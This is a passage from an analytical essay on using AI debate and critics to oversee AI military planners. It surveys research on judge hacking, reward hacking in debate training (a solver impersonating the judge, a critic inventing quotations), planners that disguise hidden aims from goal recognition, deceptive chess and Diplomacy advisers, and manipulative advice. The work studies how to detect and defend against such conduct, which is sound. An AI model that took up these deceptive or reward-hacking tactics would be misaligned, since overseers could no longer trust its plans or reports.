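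### Juries instead of single judges

Judge hacking is winning a debate by exploiting the judge's predictable mistakes instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that a varied jury might reduce the risk.

How much a jury helps depends on how independent its members are. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven 71%. If all seven make the same mistakes, a debater who can fool one can fool them all, and the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

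Carro and colleagues tested juries of both people and AI models. When they combined people's separate answers by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

AI juries did worse. Voting produced no significant gain, and seven judges were no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When no consensus was required, copies in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often if they were right (26%) than if they were wrong (18%). Discussion helped panels of seven drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%, but the researchers had also given those judges different personas, so the benefit may not come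 from the mix of models. The researchers also instructed every AI juror to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic, which makes these panels a poor guide to ordinary use.

The experiments with people suggest that a military staff would do better to have several officers judge a debate separately and vote before discussing it. This would also keep the most senior person in the room from influencing the others' votes.

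### Training models to win

Judge hacking becomes more serious when a model trains against the judge, because training makes whatever wins more common. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges of answers to school mathematics problems are easy to exploit this way, and that the ones that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that models trained against AI judges became more convincing but not more accurate.

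Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent this. Their solver, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model played the critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge did not change during training and was not given the right answers.

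Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by adding remarks to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the comparison rests on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. When nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy does not fall if they train for too long.

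The result depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw. In the port example, 150 words would be enough to point out the unguarded radar, but perhaps not to show why a timetable with forty dependent movements will fail.

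Even with a limit, the critic did not learn to be honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic with the right answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly at convincing the judge which were which.

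Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which training again made the solver more accurate. But the critic learned to win with harsh and baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A commander who relied on such a judge's verdicts would turn down good plans, even if the training had improved the planner.

### Why the results disagree

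Several of these findings seem to contradict each other. Khan and colleagues' AI judges benefited from debate, while most of Carro and colleagues' did not. The most likely reason is that Carro and colleagues' judges already knew the subject. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the true statement 85% of the time before the debate when it was given no instruction about what to believe, which left little room for improvement. Afterwards it did so 79% of the time, a drop that could be chance. Khan and colleagues' judges had never read the story being debated, so they could not have known what was in it.

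The skill gap between debater and judge also matters. A judge nearly as good as the debaters has little to learn from them, and one far weaker cannot follow their arguments. This may be why the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72% to 48% in the same study. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 85% to 90%. But the human judges presumably had the largest gap and still gained, so the gap cannot be the whole explanation. Carro and colleagues offer the idea only tentatively, since they did not vary the gap directly.

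Studies also disagree about how adversarial debate needs to be. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. The critics in Elasky's study had not been trained to win, so their opening statements were mostly sincere and left little to correct. There is more for a rebuttal to correct when a critic has learned to bluff.

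Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques for each of 28 problems and favouring those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs showed no benefit from a critic that was not trained alongside the solver.

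Both results could be right. Picking the best of ten solutions can only reward things the model already writes. During long training, the model can discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such tricks.

A commander would run a debate about a plan only once, as Elasky and colleagues did. But the planners would probably have gone through long training, and some of it may have rewarded them for persuading an evaluator. It would be safer to assume that they can bluff, and to let each side answer the other.

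### What does not carry over to war plans

Every experiment on accuracy described here used questions with known answers, and the researchers needed those answers to tell whether debate worked. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether a critic outperforms the judge on the relevant kind of problem before relying on the critic. A staff could do this for bridge loads or fuel consumption, but not for whole campaigns, because nobody knows how the rejected plans would have turned out. Past wars are an imperfect substitute, since the models' training data may include their outcomes.

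The answers were also either right or wrong, whereas a plan can be good against one enemy response and bad against another. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk when a question has no objective answer. Carro and colleagues' 2025 study is one of the few to use such questions, mostly moral dilemmas. Before each debate, the researchers recorded which side a model consistently took, then described to it a judge likely to favour the other side. The models tended to switch to the judge's side, although they were more persuasive when arguing for their original one. Two planners that knew a commander's preferences might likewise both argue for what the commander favoured, and neither might present the option the commander most needed to hear about.

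Almost none of the debaters had a concealed purpose, either. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied games that involve deception, but the closest debate experiment is a test in which Kenton and colleagues secretly told the solver to give wrong answers. At first the solver obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then removed the behaviour because correct answers were an easier way to win. This worked because the secret instruction conflicted with the task. A planner with a hidden aim of leaving the radar exposed could do so while relieving the port as ordered, so rewarding correct answers would not remove that aim.

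## How a plan that meets its stated aim can serve another one

Suppose the judge in the port example rules correctly on everything, and the northern plan wins its debate. Neither side lied, but the radar site never came up because it has no bearing on whether the plan would relieve the port, which was the question being debated. The southern planner knew about the radar but had no reason to mention it, since the judge could not consider it in the ruling.

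### Two questions about the same plan

Whether a plan will work depends on roads, weather and the enemy, but its purpose depends on why the planner chose it over other plans that would also have worked. If only one plan could relieve the port, every competent planner would propose it, whatever its other aims. The proposal would reveal nothing about those aims, but they would not have shaped the plan either. If the stated aim leaves enough choices open that many plans would work, a planner with a second aim can search for the one that serves that aim best and still achieve the stated aim almost as well.

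The commander could instead ask the debaters to argue about the plan's purpose, but a claim about purpose is hard to break into parts a judge can check. The judge can check that the plan exposes the radar and that other plans would relieve the port about as well, but can only infer whether the planner took the northern road in order to expose the radar.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how badly an adviser can mislead a client without contradicting anything the client knows. A doctor knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. The doctor gives an AI adviser a yes-or-no fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The patients who need the treatment are exactly those in the smaller group, but the adviser reports that nobody in that group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches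 the total the doctor knows, and the doctor treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it.

That adviser has to lie, so a critic with the right data could catch it. But a planner can pursue a hidden purpose without lying if the stated aim leaves it enough choices.

### A game that punishes favourites

*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the same difficulty in ordinary AI work. Many tasks, such as writing code or giving research advice, have a large number of correct answers. A misaligned system could choose correct answers that still do harm, for example by leaving an opening for a later attack. It could also pass hidden messages through its choice of answers. The team calls this the exploitable search problem.

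An obvious remedy is to make the system choose at random among the good answers. But if developers simply reward variety, the system can vary only details that don't matter. A coding assistant could rename variables, and a military planner could shift departure times by a minute while still exposing the radar in every version.

The team proposes a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice does the task. Before she answers, Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers "evil", though the label need not reflect real harm. Alice wins if her answer passes the test. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that passes and scores about as well. This requirement stops Bob from punishing Alice for something unavoidable, such as crossing a river that every good plan crosses.

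Suppose ten plans relieve the port equally well. Bob does best to pick one at random and label the other nine evil. Alice then wins only if she chooses the same plan, which she does one time in ten. If she had a favourite, Bob could always label it evil, so she does best to choose all ten equally often. The team argues that this pair of strategies is the game's only equilibrium if answers are either good or bad and both players have unlimited computing power. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

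To argue that randomness leads to safety, the team also assumes that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar visible score. It calls this the symmetric solutions assumption. In the port example, for every plan that removes all the radar's guards, there would be a nearly identical plan that leaves a few in place. If Alice is equally likely to choose any of these plans, she chooses a harmless one at least half the time. This requires each harmful plan to have its own harmless partner. If three harmful plans share one partner, she chooses a harmful plan three times in four.

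### Harmless only half the time

One reader of the post objected that the game could make a well-behaved system worse. If Bob has tests that detect real harm, he can also use them in reverse and label the harmless answers evil. An Alice who would otherwise always give harmless answers would then have to give harmful ones about half the time to avoid being predictable. The reader saw no way to reduce that share to nearly zero.

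The team replied that the half comes from the simplifying assumption. In most tasks, it expects harmless answers to far outnumber harmful ones, so an even choice among answers would nearly always produce a harmless one. The reader answered that this relies on a perfectly even choice, which is impractical to compute. The game was meant to avoid that computation by limiting Bob to a small set of tests, such as those a short prompt can express. The team then separated three goals. The game might stop Alice from always giving the same kind of answer, and it might stop her from consistently pursuing one side aim across many tasks. The third goal, making every harmful answer rare, would need a much stronger assumption, and the team doubted that this assumption held for hidden flaws in code.

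The second goal would be useful to a headquarters that used one planner for hundreds of routine decisions, because a planner that chose unpredictably could not steadily work towards another aim. It offers little to a commander who has one port to relieve and one radar to lose. The team limited the problem to tasks where no single failure is catastrophic. The post reports no experiments, but it suggests training a model to write insecure code and testing whether the game brings the rate of flaws back to normal.

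The same reader preferred to penalise an AI system for departing from what a skilled person would do next. This should discourage strange choices, but the team pointed out that it also limits the system to roughly human ability. It would penalise a superhuman planner for the moves that make it worth having.

*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a simpler kind of randomness. The user picks a random mathematical rule that only one in, say, 10,000 possible answers satisfies, and accepts only answers that meet both the standard and the rule. If a million plans meet the standard and ten of them are dangerous, about 100 plans will also satisfy the rule, and the chance that they include a dangerous one is at most 0.1%.

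The random rule works only if dangerous plans are rare. Gwern, a commenter on the post, argued that they are often common. In his example, an AI system planning a search for a cancer cure has to choose between two respectable database programs, one of which is easier to set up insecurely. A system trying to leak its own code would pick that program every time and could defend the choice with only true reasons. Another commenter replied that the rule would choose among the complete plans that survived, so the system could not pick the one decision that mattered.

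Even a small choice of plans can be enough when the harm is simple. Suppose half of all good plans expose the radar and the random rule leaves only two plans. There is a 75% chance that at least one of them exposes the radar, so a planner free to choose between them raises the chance of exposure from 50% to 75%. With 100 plans left, it would almost certainly find one that exposes the radar. Random rules therefore protect well against an elaborate plot but very little against a plan that just leaves a site unguarded.

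### Inferring a purpose from choices

Randomness may limit the harm from a hidden purpose, but it does not reveal whether there was one. To find out, the staff would have to work back from the planner's choices to its aims, a task that computer scientists call goal recognition. The usual method is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | plan) = P(plan | goal) × P(goal) / P(plan)

Here P(goal) is the probability the staff gave to a goal before seeing the plan, and P(plan | goal) is the probability that a planner with that goal would choose this plan. P(plan) is the probability of the plan averaged over all the goals the staff is considering.

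The hard part is calculating P(plan | goal). *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how to do this with ordinary planning software. The method assumes that an agent is more likely to choose a low-cost plan for reaching its goal than a high-cost one. For each possible goal, the software finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. If the first costs Δ more than the second, the odds that an agent with that goal would act as observed are exp(−βΔ), where β measures how reliably the agent prefers lower-cost plans.

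They illustrate this with an agent that moves across a grid towards one of six points without taking the shortest path to any of them. After three steps, three of the points are the most likely destinations. After seven, the most likely are one of those three and a fourth point. By the eleventh step, only the true destination remains likely.

The accuracy of the inference depends on the planner that computes the costs. In one set of tests, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the observer had to work out which. With exact costs, the right word was always among those the observer ranked most likely. With costs from a fast planner that stopped at the first solution it found, the right word was among them only 73% of the time, even when the observer saw every move.

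For a complicated plan, a military staff cannot compute how well each option serves the stated aim and each other aim they suspect, but a rival planner could do this for them. The rival does not need to know how the first planner reasons.

In the port example, with values in place of costs, a planner that cares only about relieving the port values the northern road one point more than the southern one. If β is 0.1 per point, it would take the northern road 52% of the time. A planner that also valued exposing the radar, adding 29 points to the northern road's value, would take that road 95% of the time.

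Suppose the staff starts with a 5% probability that the planner wants the radar exposed. This figure is a placeholder, since nobody has measured it for real planners. The northern road is 95% likely if the planner wants the radar exposed and 50% likely if it is honest, so the probability of a hidden purpose after one such choice is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 9%.

The probability is about 27% after three independent choices that all favour exposing the radar, and it passes 50% after five and 95% after ten. If taking the northern road forces the planner to use the radar's guards, the road and the guards are not independent and count as one choice.

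The calculation also shows which parts of a plan deserve attention. If the northern road were 20 points better for relieving the port, an honest planner would nearly always take it too, so the choice would be no evidence of another aim. A choice that made the stated aim harder to reach would be much stronger evidence. If an honest planner would make such a choice only 5% of the time, seeing it once would raise the probability of another aim from 5% to 50%.

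### Swapping the suspect choice

A 27% chance of a hidden purpose doesn't justify condemning a planner, but it is too high to ignore. The commander may not have to decide whether the purpose exists, because the staff can replace the suspect choice with the rival's and estimate how much the change lowers the chance of achieving the stated aim. If the column takes the southern road and the guards stay at the radar, the chance of relieving the port falls from 80% to 79%. A commander who accepts that reduction defeats the suspected purpose without having to prove it existed.

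This substitution test is close to Bob's last move in the unexploitable search game, producing an equally good answer without the supposed fault. It also suits debate, because the commander only needs to know whether the substitute is good enough, not which plan is better. If the northern planner objects that the column needs the radar's guards to secure the river crossing, the two sides can debate that claim as usual.

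The staff should swap out as little of the plan as possible. Keeping the northern road but leaving the guards in place would show whether the road or the missing guards mattered to the planner. A planner could protect a suspect choice by building the rest of the plan around it, so that any single change seemed to weaken the plan. The rival should therefore be free to rework the whole plan after the swap, so that the staff can fairly compare the best plan that guards the radar with the best plan that does not. The rival could also have a hidden purpose, so its replacement needs the same scrutiny.

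If guarding the radar really does cut the chance of success from 80% to 60%, the test cannot show whether the planner was honest, because an honest planner would probably have exposed the radar too. The commander has to decide whether protecting the radar is worth a 20-point drop in the chance of success.

Fudenberg and Liang recommend limiting the adviser's influence in advance. If only a quarter of patients need a treatment, and the doctor gives the adviser a fact that singles out 1% of all patients, a malicious adviser can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The limit also reduces how much good an honest adviser can do. A commander could similarly fix some of the free choices before the planner starts, for instance by ordering that the radar keep its guards. But it is harder to know how much harm this prevents, because a single choice in a war plan can matter more than a hundred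 others.

### Many aims fit the same choices

Like goal recognition, inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, but it doesn't start with a short list of candidates. Ng and Russell (2000) observed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the same behaviour would be optimal for many different goals. A planner might choose the northern road to expose the radar, but equally to spare the villages in the south or to keep a favoured unit out of danger.

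Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the stronger result that an observer cannot learn an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how it plans. An agent that pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the actions that serve it worst. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the agent has no preferences and just does what it does.

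This is less damaging here than it sounds, because the staff can reasonably assume that a planner that keeps winning wargames does not plan backwards. A more serious alternative is that the planner is indifferent to anything it was not asked to protect. Gwern also described an AI system with no hidden aim, whose plan for a cancer cure omitted a database password because nobody had asked about security. A planner told only to relieve the port might strip troops from every site the commander forgot to mention, because more troops make the relief more likely. It would then expose the radar nearly every time, so the exposure would not be evidence of a hidden purpose.

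The staff can also suspect hidden aims in an honest plan. If they consider 100 possible hidden aims, each depending on three free choices with two equally likely options, an honest plan would match about 12 of the aims on all three choices by chance. Staff who look for a sinister pattern only after reading the plan will therefore probably find one. It would be better to write down the suspected aims, and the choices that would serve them, before the planner submits anything.

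### Honest planners have habits

The 50% figure for an honest planner was based on the assumption that it had no habits, but language models do have them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that the training that makes models helpful and safe also makes them less random, and easier to beat in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a good player must be unpredictable. An honest planner might prefer northern roads because its training examples used them more often, or might always add spare troops to a relief column.

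The table shows how much this matters. Both columns use an initial 5% chance that the planner wants the radar exposed and an assumed 95% chance that such a planner makes each choice.

| Choices that favour exposing the radar | Hidden purpose, if an honest planner makes each choice 50% of the time | Hidden purpose, if an honest planner makes each choice 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% |
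| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 57% | 6% |
| 10 | 97% | 8% |

Ten suspicious choices are nearly conclusive evidence in one column but nearly worthless in the other, so the staff needs to know how the planner behaves when its choices can't serve a hidden aim. The staff could give it many similar problems with no radar and count how often it takes the northern road. They could also move the radar to the southern road and run the original problem again. A planner that habitually favors the northern road should still take it, while one that chooses routes to expose the radar should change its route or give another reason for removing the guards.

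*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which experiments like this could, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design the test situations. The agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it perfectly into new situations, and no military staff could be sure that an AI planner does either.

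Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that observing an AI system's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. In their example, a medical AI system knows exactly how well each of two treatments works, and an observer has complete data on the results. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit all the earlier data but imply different treatments for these patients. The observer cannot tell which belief the system holds, and so cannot predict its choice. Observation can sometimes rule out some decisions, and this is more likely if the new situation was common in the earlier data. This is a reason to test a military AI planner on problems that closely resemble the coming operation,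 although a planner that recognised the tests could still behave differently in them.

### Planners that disguise their aims

A planner that knows how the staff infers its goals can choose steps that mislead them. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) treats deceptive planning as the reverse of goal recognition. A step is deceptive if it leaves the true goal looking no more likely than any of the others. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the agent might as well head straight for its goal.

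Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested whether an observer could learn to overcome such deception. Agents crossed grids towards one of five goals, 400 times in a row. The observer saw roughly the first half of each path, guessed the goal, and was then told the correct one. It soon learned to guess the goals of agents that kept to a fixed style of deception. When an agent anticipated how the observer would learn, its goal stayed much harder to guess, and its paths were only slightly longer. A military staff would be worse off than this observer, because nobody tells it the planner's true aim afterwards.

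The staff is better placed in another respect, because it can read every step of a plan before approving it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that deception is hard when the observer sees everything, since a robot must eventually go to its real destination. But a military planner can serve both of its aims with the same plan. The column goes to the port as stated, and the radar loses its guards on the way. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) describes how an agent can deliberately build a plan whose visible actions are consistent with several goals.

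A planner whose aim depends on many choices may have to give up much of that aim to disguise it. If it took the option that exposed a site only 60% of the time instead of 95%, the staff would need around 150 free choices on average, instead of about six, to raise their suspicion from 5% to 50%. But the planner would get the result it wanted only slightly more often than by chance. A planner whose aim involved only one radar site could behave perfectly everywhere else without giving up any of that aim.

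The same research suggests a countermeasure called legible planning, in which an agent picks the actions that make its goal easiest to infer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models the observer as a goal recogniser that applies Bayes' rule. Under this approach, a commander could require that when several options serve the stated aim, the planner take the one that fits the suspected aims worst. A planner that left the radar unguarded would then have broken an explicit rule, and a critic could point this out without proving a motive. The rule protects only against aims that someone has listed as suspect.

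### Purposes that people could not recognise

Some aims may be impossible to list because no one could state them in words. In the Alignment Newsletter's summary, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. He calls everything else a model has learned inaccessible. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes an imaginary world where people have machine learning but have not discovered Newton's laws. A model trained on a few hundred days of observations predicts the planets' movements accurately, but nobody can get the laws of motion out of it.

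Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, apply the idea to plans. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would look good only because they tampered with the cameras. The model uses information about the tampering to make its prediction, but nobody has a reliable way to make it report that information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu regarded this as an open problem.

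A rival planner's objection can be as hard for a staff to check as the original plan. Anyone can understand that a radar is unguarded once a critic points it out. But suppose the rival detects that forty small choices about supply and timing will together leave an ally dependent on one railway in two years' time, and can support this only with patterns from millions of simulations. Neither planner might then be able to find the weak step in the other's case, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

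The substitution test still works to some extent, because nobody has to name the hidden aim. The staff could ask several planners for alternatives to all forty choices, keep those that still meet the commander's standard, and pick among them at random. The original planner would then have much less influence over the railway, even if nobody worked out why it mattered.

The lot helps only where good alternatives exist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do. If a planner's strange choice raised the chance of relieving the port from 50% to 80%, and no rival could match it by other means, the commander would face the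 same decision.

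## Whether a weaker player can spot a deceptive adviser

When a commander cannot follow a plan and the staff cannot find substitutes for its strangest parts, the commander has to decide how far to trust the planner. Chess is convenient for studying that decision because strong players can advise weak ones, and a chess program can then measure how good the advice was.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed training two kinds of AI chess adviser, one that tries to make its player win and one that tries to make its player lose. The player would not know which kind was advising. A hostile adviser has to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. If it gives too much good advice to build trust, the player may reach a position strong enough to win without help. An honest adviser also has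 trouble earning trust, because the best move can look strange to a weaker player, and a hostile adviser can copy anything the honest one says in its own defence.

It can make sense to follow an adviser that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors, so a guess is right 10% of the time. Following an adviser who knows the right door and has a 20% chance of being honest raises that to 20%. A player who could do well alone has more to lose by following the advice. A commander with a workable plan from the staff has less reason to gamble on an opaque one than a commander with no other plan.

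### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 volunteers tried a version of this with human advisers. A weaker player faced a computer and took advice from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the weaker one lose. All four shared an online chat, so the advisers could dispute each other's suggestions.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player rated roughly 850 had three advisers rated roughly 1,550 and faced a computer that the organiser put at between 1,200 and 1,300. On an Elo scale like this one, someone rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% against them. The player won, so the advice probably helped even though two of the three advisers were lying, but the computer also played worse than the advisers had expected.

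The player did much worse at identifying the liars. One liar confessed near the end, and the player then put a 70% chance on the other liar being the honest adviser. That liar had mostly suggested good moves, planning to betray the player later, but the game ended first. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move, this liar made up a warning that the queen might get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the warning may have saved the game for the player.

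The player concentrated on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers. If all three advisers agreed on a move, the player took that as a strong sign that the move was good. The player also avoided positions that looked risky, whoever recommended them.

In the second game the player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1,900 on Chess.com. The novice lost. With time running short, one liar urged him to take a rook. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but the novice took the rook at once and lost his queen in return. Afterwards he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture had been lying. He had not realised that there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

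The winner was good at choosing moves but poor at identifying the liar, and the loser was the reverse, so these are separate skills. For a commander, choosing good moves probably matters more, since a good plan from a dishonest planner is still useful if the staff can remove the harmful part.

These results are weak evidence, though, because the organiser ran only two games and no comparison games with only honest advisers or with none. Participants also disagreed about what the second game had tested. The organiser partly blamed the short time limit and the novice's trouble with chess notation, which caused at least one unintended move. One reader answered that people advised by a much more capable AI system will also be confused and short of time, so the test should include those conditions. Another thought that a novice who kept misreading the notation would lose even with three honest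 advisers.

The organiser was more worried by how the argument changed as the skill gap widened. In the second game, the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than two moves ahead, so they had to argue from general strategic ideas, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. One reader concluded that debate is a poor safety method, because both sides can appeal to general principles while the right move depends on details the weaker player cannot judge. The formal debate rules are meant to avoid this by narrowing the dispute to one small claim, but neither game used them.

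In a follow-up, *AI debate*, a chess player posted two positions online and wrote the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive adviser. All three readers who chose a move in the first position picked the deceptive adviser's. One of them first sided with the honest adviser but grew suspicious because its argument ran too many moves ahead to check. The author admitted that the position was a poor choice because the two moves were close in strength.

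In the second position, which was a better test, the same reader could question both advisers and ended up 75% confident in the deceptive one. The move it recommended turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The reader had questioned the honest adviser about other lines of play, but never about the false claim that made the bad move look safe. The advisers were not allowed to answer each other. In a proper debate, the honest one could have attacked that claim without being asked.

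### What suspicion costs

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, tested suspicion among AI chess players. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed and voted on each move, and in some games one of them secretly argued for bad moves. The copies were equally capable, so the experiment did not test weak players with strong advisers. The table shows the group's median advantage, in pawns, at the end of 20 games. A single copy playing alone finished level.

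| Group | No warning | Warned that one member might be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| All honest, one a weak player | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| One hostile, early tactics | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| One hostile, most damaging tactics | −2.8 | +1.5 |

The warning helped a great deal when a member of the group was hostile, but it did harm when nobody was. Warned agents acted as if they were certain that a hostile member was present. They accused honest colleagues, particularly weak players, and sometimes themselves.

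As a rough estimate, treating these medians as averages, a warning is worthwhile against the most damaging tactics if a hostile agent is present in more than about 26% of games. For the early tactics, the threshold is about 45%. If only 5% of planners had a hidden purpose, a general warning to the staff would usually make decisions worse. A commander might still give one to avoid a single disaster.

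The same model also judged the finished discussions poorly, missing 61% of the hostile agents. A small separate model did better after training on thousands of labelled examples. It flagged the most damaging agents in only 34% of their turns, but a single flag removed an agent for the rest of the game. It expelled the hostile agent in 89% of games and an honest one only once, and the group then did about as well as if everyone had been honest. A commander with one plan to approve would not get so many chances to catch a hostile planner, and nobody has a set of labelled examples of military planners with hidden purposes.

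*Four Bridges* (2026) found a similar downside to suspicion in a game where one AI agent has information the others lack. Across the models tested, the informed agent behaved deceptively 73% of the time on average, so the others had good reason to be suspicious. But when it gave an honest warning about a deadly room, the agents that challenged the warning entered the room about twice as often as those that did not.

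### Lies in Diplomacy and in everyday advice

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, so a player who promises support can attack instead. Only one player can win, so alliances eventually break down. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared how human players and Cicero, an AI system built by Meta, use deception and persuasion. The paper looked for lies by comparing players' messages with their initial plans and final orders. This method requires the final orders, so it can't warn the victim in time.

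In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave players advice from a version of Cicero in a dozen games, and the advice helped novices compete with experienced players. A player who distrusts every adviser gives up this benefit. But the advisers were honest, so the experiment did not test whether players could spot lies.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector based on who stands to gain from a proposal. Suppose Austria asks Italy to move an army and promises something in return. The program uses Cicero's estimates of each player's prospects to calculate three quantities:

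- the bait, which is how much Italy gains by agreeing if Austria keeps its promise
- the switch, which is how much worse off Italy is if it agrees and Austria breaks the promise
- the edge, which is how much Austria gains when Italy agrees and Austria follows its own plan

A classifier combines these with the wording of the message. On 1,000 messages, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, it flagged 20, 19 of them correctly, and missed about three-quarters of the lies. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, caught 55% of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 truthful ones. It is small and now old, so current models may do better.

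The detector could help with an opaque plan because it doesn't need the proposer's reasons. A rival planner could estimate who would gain if the commander approved the northern road. But everyone in Diplomacy knows that the other players want territory, whereas a staff would have to repeat the calculation for each aim it suspected. The detector also needs an explicit proposal to test, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed contained none. It would likewise have nothing to test if a planner never mentioned the radar.

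Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on records of past games, so it is unclear whether it would help someone during play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests having two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, with only one using the detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time, so any extra wins by the player who has it measure its value, and nobody has to label individual lies. A staff college could test an AI critic the same way by giving it to one of two evenly matched teams, both advised by a planner with a secret aim.

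People can resist a manipulative adviser if they learn what it is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek everyday advice from an AI model. The model had instructions to push them towards a harmful aim, such as taking bigger risks with money. Some participants saw notices that identified the model's manipulative tactics and the aims behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim than those of participants who saw no notices.

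But the notices came from the adviser's record of which tactic it had chosen. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs little more often than chance. A military staff would have only the planner's text, and would not know whether to trust any account the planner gave of its own intentions.

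### Oversight as the gap grows

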